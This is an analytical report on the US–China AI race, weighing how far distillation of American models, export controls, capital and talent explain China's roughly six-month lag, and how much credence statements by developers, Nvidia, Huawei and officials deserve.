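A follower can't overtake the leader by copying, because the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. In Gan's model, diffusion shrinks with the gap and stops when the follower catches up. After that, the follower can pass the leader only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress. Abiri is right that any particular American advantage disappears within months, but the lead can last much longer if American companies keep producing new advantages.

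Diffusion also depends on how much the leader reveals. If companies published less, guarded their models better and lost fewer employees to rivals, d would be smaller. If it were half as large, the lag in Gan's example would double to about 16 months. Chips would then matter more, because doubling the follower's research speed would shorten the lag by two and a half months instead of just over one. The controls may have had little effect on the lag partly because methods spread so easily, and they could do more in a more secretive industry.

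Reinforcement learning may be harder to copy than initial training. It relies on environments, collections of automatically marked practice tasks, which a developer can keep private even if it publishes the model. It also used little compute in early reasoning models, at most 15% of R1's total. DeepSeek's quick success with R1 therefore doesn't show that a follower could cheaply reproduce a much larger run.

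A follower can get around some of this difficulty by buying environments instead of building them all. tilmanr and Schaeffer list environments bought from American suppliers among the sources of Chinese capability. So far the difficulty hasn't visibly lengthened the lag, which was still about six months on the ECI in the summer of 2026, long after OpenAI had come to rely on reinforcement learning.

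## How much do Chinese developers gain by training on the outputs of American models?

Training on American models' outputs has probably shortened China's lag by between a few weeks and five months, but nobody has measured the gain for a frontier model. There is good evidence that several Chinese developers did this on a large scale, but it mostly shows how much output they collected and gives little indication of how much their models improved.

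### What a student model learns

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes the everyday meaning of "distillation" from the original, narrower one. In the original method, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't normally reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to use the cruder method of collecting the teacher's answers and training the student to predict them.

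A model trained on another model's answers learns most when those answers include the reasoning behind them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which could solve under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and bare answers raised that to 3%, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The advantage of including reasoning was much smaller on harder mathematics problems, where training on bare answers raised the score from 1% to 11% and training on reasoning raised it to between 12% and 16%.

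Distillation, or training on the outputs of another model (the teacher), saves money because the teacher supplies material that a developer would otherwise have to buy or compute. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren's employer, the AI company Zyphra, prefers to use models because they are much cheaper. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the answers of the model it is training or to clean up its training data.

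Some abilities transfer poorly from one model to another, especially when the model being trained is small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but 62% on graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

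A model that already performs well may gain nothing from training on another model's outputs. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test before training on a larger Qwen model's solutions and 67.8% afterwards. When the training data left out the reasoning, its score fell to 31.4%. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. *TraceForge* (2026), which promotes a service selling this kind of training data, reports that student models learned programming better from Claude Fable 5's answers when a second model rewrote the reasoning in the style of the student's own model family.

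### Accusations and replies

In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI cited accounts associated with DeepSeek employees as evidence (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese developers and counted their exchanges with Claude.

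| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It summarised those records but didn't publish them. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI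 model capabilities*.

The US government then made its own accusations. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment.

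China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless", according to Osmonbekov. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson had already argued in July that Washington had no evidence, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that Chinese releases follow American ones too closely for copying to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). A very short gap between releases could rule out copying from a particular American model, but not from its predecessors. Developers can also switch to a new model quickly, and Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

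### Traces in the models themselves

Outsiders have found signs of distillation without relying on the accusers' records. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to guess which company's model wrote a text. The three most accurate models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and by Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% by Kimi K2.6, the two releases before K3, to Moonshot. Kimi K3 also shares some of Claude's particular habits, such as its dry wit.

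The method makes mistakes. The other two guessers also attributed most texts by the much older Kimi K2 to Claude, although they found fewer of Claude's habits in them. A second approach compares how models use software tools. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that training a model on Claude's outputs raised its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) applies a statistical test to R1 and other models with undisclosed training data, but treats the results as preliminary.

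The Chinese ministry was right that American companies also train on other developers' outputs. Desai and colleagues' guessers attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model.

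Together, the company records and the stylistic evidence make it very likely that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale, though a model can write like Claude without being as capable.

### How much capability it added

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, roughly estimated how much data Moonshot and MiniMax collected. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens together. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion. Lambert thinks the amount the two companies collected could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that it was crucial or that its effect on the US–China lag would be easy to measure.

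He calls DeepSeek's share negligible, but at the same rate its 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into smaller models. The number of tokens therefore doesn't settle whether the share was negligible. How DeepSeek used them matters more, and some of the exchanges were for grading or rewording sensitive answers.

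Epoch AI estimates that matching the distilled Qwen models without distillation would have taken several times as much initial training compute on the science test and at least a hundred times as much on the mathematics test. The saving looks smaller across a broader range of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, and distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it. Its evidence comes mostly from small distilled models, so the saving may be different for a model as large as Kimi K3.

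If distillation multiplies a Chinese developer's effective compute by k, the lag formula implies that it shortens the lag by 12 × ln(k) / ln(G) months, where G is again the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year.

| Saving from distillation | Months gained if G = 40 | Months gained if G = 12 | Lag without distillation, if it is six months now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
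| Twofold | 2.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 to 9.3 months |
| Threefold | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.6 to 11.3 months |
| Fivefold | 5.2 | 7.8 | 11.2 to 13.8 months |
| Tenfold | 7.5 | 11.1 | 13.5 to 17.1 months |

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has given the most explicit estimate of the gain in months. Seth reported that in July Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 without distillation. This implies a gain of six to nine months, or a 3.5-fold to 16-fold saving. Seth does not report how Chhabra reached these figures.

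Chhabra's estimate is hard to reconcile with what is known about compute. For a tenfold compute ratio, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 to 11 months, but the actual lag is about six. Distillation, published methods, open weights and every other advantage of following would therefore together shorten the lag by only 1.5 to 5 months. He could still be right if progress at the frontier is slower than most estimates suggest, with G between about 5 and 10, or if something else is holding Chinese developers back.

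Another rough check is to look at how much R1 improved on V3. Reasoning training added almost seven ECI points, or about six months of progress at the American frontier's recent pace. American outputs could therefore account for at most about six months of progress in this step. They probably account for much less, because DeepSeek also trained an experimental version that learned to reason without any examples to imitate. This estimate excludes anything V3 itself had learned from American models.

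### Results on unfamiliar tests

If distillation mostly copies the skills that popular benchmarks measure, distilled models should do worse on tests their developers didn't expect. An American diplomatic cable, quoted by GMA Network, claims that distilled models perform comparably to the originals on select benchmarks but don't match their full performance. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this, since the model was two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's.

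Desai and colleagues ran another unfamiliar test, asking models to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text and which of the two had come up with its ideas. Kimi K3.1 Pro got both right 63% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 91% for the best current American models. In October, by contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro was within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index.

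These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distillation, because training heavily on benchmark-like tasks would produce the same pattern. The pattern also has exceptions. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that distilled models are no longer consistently inferior, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A clean measurement would require two large models trained identically except for the American outputs, and no developer has published such a comparison.

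### The case that it matters little

Beren thinks people greatly exaggerate how much Chinese developers gain from training on American models' outputs. Reinforcement learning brings the largest gains, and there a model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers can interfere. Copied reasoning helps a model get started, but DeepSeek's experimental version of R1 learned to reason without it, though less efficiently. Beren thinks the harder problems are building good training environments and grading answers reliably, which a developer has to solve itself.

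Lambert largely agrees in a later post, *How distillation is used today*. He expects copied answers to be most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He also thinks Kimi K3 came out too soon for Fable 5 to have affected it, which contradicts Kratsios. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers several kinds of misuse, including distillation, between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved models of the Fable or Mythos class.

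Chinese developers' own efficiency work must explain some of their progress. For example, they have developed attention methods that need less compute, which they could not have copied from American models' outputs because a model's answers don't reveal its internal design. But unlike distillation from a stronger model, these methods also help American developers once they are public.

If distillation ended, Chinese developers might also lose less than they now gain from it. Beren points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples instead. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies. Harm to the independents could still lengthen China's lag, because companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have built many of the country's best models.

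### Does distillation replace chips?

Training on answers collected from an American model takes few advanced chips, although Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires them. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. For a model like R1, with 37 billion active parameters, 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²² operations, less than 3% of the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3. Generating the answers is more compute-intensive, and that happens on the American company's chips. Lambert therefore describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, especially for developers that have money but can't buy enough hardware.

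A developer still needs its own chips for the rest of the work. It has to train a capable base model, or start from someone else's, and then run its own reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore lets a developer do more with the chips it has, but it is of little use to one with hardly any. In the lag formula, extra chips shorten the lag by the same amount whether or not the developer distils.

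### What distillation could hide

If distillation cut China's lag from ten months to six, the factors holding China back would add up to ten months, so the controls could be responsible for more delay than the six-month gap suggests. But they wouldn't account for all four extra months, because some would be due to American companies' greater spending.

If distillation shortens the lag by only a few weeks, the six-month lag is stronger evidence against the compute explanation. Supporters of that explanation would need another reason why developers with a tenth of the compute are only six months behind, such as the rapid spread of published methods.

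Anthropic wrote in February that it is a mistake to take Chinese progress as proof that the controls are failing, because much of that progress depends on distillation. Wildeford and Bearman make a similar argument in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, and compare the situation to the "missile gap", when American officials overestimated the Soviet arsenal. They concede, however, that how much distillation helps is "unclear and disputed". The argument holds only if it helps a lot, and it would be circular to infer that from the short lag between American and Chinese models, which distillation is supposed to explain.

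The controls may also be one reason Chinese developers distil so much. If they did it because they were short of chips, the months they gained count towards the controls' net effect, just as efficiency gains would. But xAI and Thinking Machines, which the controls don't restrict, also trained on the outputs of other companies' models. Chinese developers would probably have done much of it anyway, because it is cheap.

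## How do developers in countries free of the controls compare?

Developers in France, South Korea, Japan and Canada are allowed to buy any AI chip they can afford, yet the best evaluated models from outside the United States and China trail China's. Being allowed to buy the best chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier. But the comparison is weak evidence about where China would stand without the controls, because none of these countries resembles China in money, companies or compute.

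A comparison group is meant to show what would have happened without the treatment. In a drug trial, the placebo group shows roughly that, because patients are assigned to it at random. But the US restricted China largely because China was its strongest rival, so China would probably be ahead of France today whether or not the controls had slowed it down.

The other countries haven't been entirely free of controls either. According to CNAS, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped compute exports to most of the world, though the US never enforced it. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has needed American licences for advanced chips since the 2023 amendments, so it hardly counts as a country free of the controls.

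### Scores outside the United States and China

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 eight days later. In Epoch AI's data from the end of that year, Qwen3 scored 139.4 on the ECI and Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9. The best American model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 146.8, so Alibaba was 7 points behind and Mistral 12. DeepSeek's R1 had already passed Mistral Medium 3's score in January, which puts France more than three months behind China. But the uncertainty intervals for Qwen3 and Mistral Medium 3 overlap slightly.

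The Artificial Analysis index covers more countries. These scores are from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* at the end of October 2026, just after Mistral released its much larger Mistral Large 4.

| Country | Best model with a score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| UAE (judging by the model's name) | K2 Horizon | 18 |
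| Canada | Command A+ | 6 |

The leaderboard lists several South Korean models, such as K-EXAONE 2.0, without an overall score, and lists no well-known Japanese model. In June, on an earlier version of the index, South Korea's Solar Pro 3 scored about 25, compared with 39 for Mistral's best model, 57 for China's and 61 for America's (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). The index's tests consist mainly of tasks in English, which may disadvantage a model built for Korean or Japanese users (Raschka, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026).

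Raschka also warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 39 in June but scores 5 on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page. Earlier in October, a newspaper placed Kimi K3.1 Pro within three points of the best American model, but it is 13 points behind in the table, probably also because the version changed. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month is probably not the main reason, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is also 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is older.

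Converting Mistral's score into months takes some guesswork, because older American models have no score on the new version. One rough method is to compare both with DeepSeek. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro scored 53 on the old version, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, had scored in June. On the new version, Mistral Large 4 beats the same DeepSeek model by three points. That puts Mistral roughly at or slightly above the American level of February, which implies a lag of about eight months. This estimate could easily be wrong by several months, since the new tests may be relatively harder for DeepSeek than for OpenAI.

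A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max from early September scores 34, so Mistral was also at least seven weeks behind China. France's lag may therefore be only a few months longer than China's, even though the difference in points looks very large. Judging by the few scores available, the other countries are further behind.

### Permission to buy chips, but few chips

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. They conclude that almost no other country can train models at the leaders' pace. If the remaining 10% applies to ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, all other countries together have about two million, compared with China's 2.8 million.

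France and Canada have less compute than China and worse models, as the compute explanation would predict. Neither has plenty of chips, so the comparison can't show what happens when a country does. It does show that permission to buy chips achieves little without the money to buy them, which supports the capital-and-talent explanation.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. In China, large internet companies can pay much of that from their other businesses. Alibaba alone plans to invest $53 billion, and no French or Canadian internet company operates on that scale. Chinese developers also benefit from their home market. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put ByteDance's Doubao chatbot at 345 million monthly users. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services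 in mainland China, whereas Mistral has to compete with both in France.

China also has far more data centre capacity than most countries. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts in China, 56 in the United States, about 15 in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. The American total is only 2.3 times China's, while the United States hosts about 11 times as much AI compute. The capacity figures cover all data centres, many of which contain no AI chips, but they suggest that a lack of buildings or electricity isn't what keeps China behind.

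Copying should help all these countries, since French and Korean developers can read the same papers and download the same open models as Chinese ones. If following were enough to keep any developer close to the frontier, their models should be about as good as China's. The follower explanation therefore works only if a follower must also have a good deal of its own money and compute. Chinese developers may also distil more from American models, but there is no good measure of how much Mistral or the Korean companies do it.

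### Where the researchers are

China doesn't appear to be short of AI researchers. Adamson and colleagues point out that it produces more doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States, though only a small fraction of those graduates could work on a frontier model. Nearly all of DeepSeek's technical team also seems to have trained in China.

Stanford HAI ranks Switzerland and Singapore highest in AI researchers and developers per head, but neither country has built a frontier model. A large training run costs about as much in Zurich as in Beijing, so a country's total resources matter more than its resources per head.

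Mistral had talent but not much money. By January 2024 it had hired over half of the team that worked on Meta's LLaMA, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*. It could buy any Nvidia chip, and its chief executive said its purpose was to be the most capital-efficient company in AI. Fifteen months later, Mistral Medium 3 was still 12 points behind o3. Skilled people and legal access to chips were evidently not enough to catch up, although a single company could have failed for many other reasons.

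Many Chinese researchers work in the United States. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, attributes this to higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. Others return to China. Wang doesn't say how many move in either direction, so his account can't show whether China is losing more expertise than it gains, or whether the balance has shifted since 2022.

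But his reasons matter for judging the controls. If some researchers leave China because they can run more experiments in California, controls that make chips scarcer in China give them more reason to go. Part of any American advantage in talent would then be an effect of the controls rather than a separate explanation for the gap. American policies that make Chinese researchers feel unwelcome would reduce that advantage.

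### Could a mix of countries stand in for China?

If a runner in a weighted vest beats several club runners without vests, the vest may still have slowed her down, because she might be much faster than they are without it. To find out how much the vest slowed her, one would need to compare her with runners who were about as fast as she was before she put it on.

The European Union comes closest to China in size, with an economy about as big. It has many researchers, and most of its members have faced no serious restriction on AI chips. Yet its leading developer is well behind China's, so a large economy with access to chips doesn't automatically produce a frontier developer. But Europe has no equivalent of Alibaba or ByteDance, and China had both before the controls began, so Europe's failure is a poor guide to what China would have achieved without the controls.

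When no single country is similar enough, economists sometimes combine several into what they call a synthetic control. They give each unaffected country a weight between zero and one, and the weights add up to one. They choose the weights so that the mix closely tracks the affected country in the years before the policy. One well-known study did this for West Germany, using a mix that included Austria and the United States to estimate what reunification did to its economy. After the policy begins, any difference between the real country and the mix is the estimated effect:

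effect = China's result − (w₁ × first country's result + w₂ × second country's result + …)

This probably can't work for Chinese AI. A weighted average can't be larger than its largest member, and only the United States is as large as China in the things that matter. For example, China has 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, while Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have 14. (A real study would use figures from before October 2022, but today's show the problem.) An average could reach 24 if the United States had a weight of 41% and a country with 2 gigawatts had a weight of 59%, but a stand-in for China that is two-fifths American would be of little use for measuring how far China is behind the United States.

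The method also needs several years of earlier results to match, but few countries had a large language model worth testing before October 2022. Researchers could match on patents or published papers instead, but a mix of countries that resembled China on those measures might still have built much better or much worse models.

Finally, the comparison works only if the controls did not affect developers in the other countries, and they may have. Chips that Nvidia couldn't sell to China may have gone to buyers elsewhere. Chinese open models also help developers around the world, and Mistral offers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own service. If the controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models, French developers have benefited from the controls, and comparing China with France would exaggerate how much the controls hurt China.

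### ByteDance and DeepSeek

Comparing two companies within China avoids the differences between countries. By one estimate, ByteDance's Seed research team has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, largely because it rents chips abroad.

ByteDance is the main tenant of a 110-megawatt data centre project in Malaysia, according to 虎嗅网's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). The first phase opened in October 2022, the month of the first chip rule, so ByteDance may have gone there for reasons unrelated to the controls. In March 2026 it was planning to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, or about 32,000 B300-equivalents, a quarter of what the average top-five Chinese developer has. ByteDance also rents from the British company Nscale, which has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing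 deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that a growing share of ByteDance's budget goes to Chinese chips.

By the lag formula, ten times the compute should put ByteDance 7.5 to 11 months ahead of DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 6.5 to 8 months behind the United States when it came out in April 2026. ByteDance should therefore have been roughly level with the best American models, or ahead of them.

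Some results do make ByteDance look strong. Its Seed 2.0 Pro ranked first among Chinese models in a March test by SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator, less than one point behind GPT-5.4, according to 新浪网's *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (2026). The test predates V4 Pro's release, and the article is a repost of uncertain origin. In June, ByteDance claimed that Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest score on GDPval, a test of realistic office work, according to 杨's *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026). Artificial Analysis gives no overall score for ByteDance's models, so its index can't confirm these results.

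ByteDance may well be ahead of DeepSeek, but there is no good evidence of a lead as long as the formula predicts. Arena's ranking for the week to 2 August 2026 had three Chinese models in the top 25, two from Alibaba and one from Moonshot, but none from ByteDance or DeepSeek. Seed's managers acknowledge being significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*.

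One reason may be that ByteDance uses its chips for many other things, including serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users and developing Seedance, which Everlyn and colleagues consider the best video generation model in the world. A popular model can quickly use up a developer's supply. Z.ai temporarily ran out of compute when demand surged after it released GLM-5, 虎嗅网 reports. Some of ByteDance's rented chips are also too new to have affected its models.

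ByteDance also says it has decided not to distil. Zhu Wenjia, a senior executive at Seed, called distillation the easiest way to launch a highly capable model within months. But Zhu's team feared that adding trillions of tokens of another model's output would make it hard to tell whether its own initial training was working. The American security agencies' September advisory on distillation fits this account, since it accused DeepSeek but not ByteDance. Distillation could therefore have made up for some of DeepSeek's disadvantage in chips, and one comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of chips.

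ByteDance's case shows that a Chinese developer can obtain far more chips than its rivals without building clearly better models, but it doesn't show how ByteDance would perform with American quantities of compute. Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five Chinese developers have about 650,000 B300-equivalents between them. Even with all of those chips, ByteDance would have less than half as much compute as the average top-five American developer.

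## What weight do statements by interested parties deserve?

Almost everyone who talks in public about whether Chinese developers are short of compute has something to gain from being believed. Their statements are still useful because some go against the speaker's own interests or could lead to legal action if false. Together, they make it very likely that Chinese developers want many more advanced chips than they can get, but they are much weaker evidence that the shortage causes their lag.

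### What Chinese developers say

The most quoted interested party is DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was chip bans, not money. He had sounded more comfortable in a 2023 interview that CSIS quotes, where he said that DeepSeek's parent had enough computing power and "ample R&D budgets" from the day DeepSeek was founded.

Technical reports contain fewer complaints. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 acknowledges that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models and attributes this to less training compute. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 simply states that the company trained the model on H800s.

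Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more pessimistic at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He gave Chinese companies at best a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China, and said that Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

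In May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November, Tencent told them it would invest less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. The statements could both be true if Tencent had set aside chips for training and ran short of chips for its cloud customers.

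Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounts in their prospectuses are more informative than the risk warnings, which are poor evidence of a shortage because companies list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Z.ai lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 190 million, and roughly 70% of its research spending went on computing services. Each company raised around $600 million from its listing, which is small compared with the budgets of American AI companies. Money was evidently a problem for these two companies, even if it was not for Liang.

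Some testimony is second-hand, and the party quoting it chose whom to quote. Anthropic, for example, quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". The executive also dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, which suggests that the remarks were aimed at officials in Beijing, who were restricting imports.

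### Sellers, rivals and governments

Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated 11 days after he resigned, has argued for years that the controls help his Chinese competitors. He repeated this in a written statement to Congress on 1 December 2026. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, his customer Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

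Two days later, under oath before the Senate Banking Committee, Huang told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about the controls and the lack of advanced Chinese chips. CSIS reports that he also described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Xi's government was paying for much of this work.

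Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, so they gain if those developers have fewer chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that America should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). OpenAI's February 2026 memo to Congress focused on distillation instead.

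US officials have contradicted one another about how many AI chips Huawei can make. According to a press report quoted in a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the White House approved H200 sales because its officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. But an official estimate from earlier in 2025 had put Huawei's output for that year at only 200,000 AI chips. Each estimate suited the policy of its time, since the government was restricting sales when it gave the low figure and was about to allow them when it gave the high one. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026), Washington had also negotiated a 25% share of the H200 revenue.

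In the same month, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, claimed that China was far behind in total computing power, and the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025) credits the controls for the gap. He and the White House could both be right about the hardware. Huawei's CloudMatrix can match Nvidia's NVL72 by linking over five times as many chips (384 versus 72), but that doesn't give China as many systems.

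Other officials have simply defended the policy, but officials rarely testify that a policy they worked on has failed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, stressed to another Senate committee that month that export controls were important.

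Chinese state media usually say that the controls have backfired. The Global Times editorial *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), for example, claims that China has advanced rapidly while Washington tightened the rules, but concedes that advanced computing power "remains important".

Many of these speakers could benefit from either claim, depending on whom they want to persuade.

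| Speaker | Gains from claiming that China is short of chips | Gains from claiming that China has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | State support, permission to import, an excuse for a weak model | Confidence among investors and customers |
| Huawei | Public money for new factories | Orders, and credit with Beijing |
| Nvidia | Investors expect large sales if the rules change | The controls look pointless |
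| Anthropic and OpenAI | The controls look effective and worth keeping | If the chips came through loopholes, a case for closing them |
| US officials | Credit for the policy | A reason to allow sales, or to tighten enforcement |
| Chinese state media | The controls look unfair | The controls look futile, and China looks strong |

### Which statements to believe

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the H200s it had licences for. This weakens Nvidia's case for relaxing American rules, since doing so achieves little if Beijing blocks the chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in Global Times on 30 November, also departs from the newspaper's usual line. It quotes a Chinese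 telecom analyst, Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time". But Xiang pointed to the high cost of large training clusters, which fits the capital-and-talent explanation at least as well as the compute explanation.

Legal liability also makes false statements riskier, since companies can face lawsuits over what they tell investors and witnesses can be prosecuted for lying to Congress. But it doesn't make people forthcoming. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang used to be certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. In nearly 12 hours of questioning by House members on 1 December, he mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall. Liability discourages definite falsehoods, so it adds weight to definite statements but hardly any to vague ones.

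When people with opposed interests agree, they are less likely to be repeating a convenient story. But rivals can benefit from the same claim. Huang and Ren both describe Huawei as a formidable chipmaker. If people believe this, Ren gains support in Beijing and Huang gains an argument for selling to China, so their agreement is weak evidence even though Nvidia and Huawei are rivals. Lin's agreement with Anthropic is stronger evidence, because Anthropic wants the controls tightened, while Lin's employer would have suffered if Washington had taken his remarks as proof that the controls worked.

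Specific claims also deserve more weight than general ones, because other people can check them. Pilz and Khan later estimated that the top American developers average about ten times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which supports the low end of Lin's range of ten to 100 times and makes the high end look exaggerated. Nobody can check the editorial's "leaps and bounds" in this way.

### Liang's complaint

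Liang had some reason to claim in 2024 that DeepSeek was short of chips. The claim could attract official help, and it would excuse DeepSeek if its models fell behind. He also faced no legal penalty for exaggerating, since DeepSeek was a private company and he was talking to a journalist.

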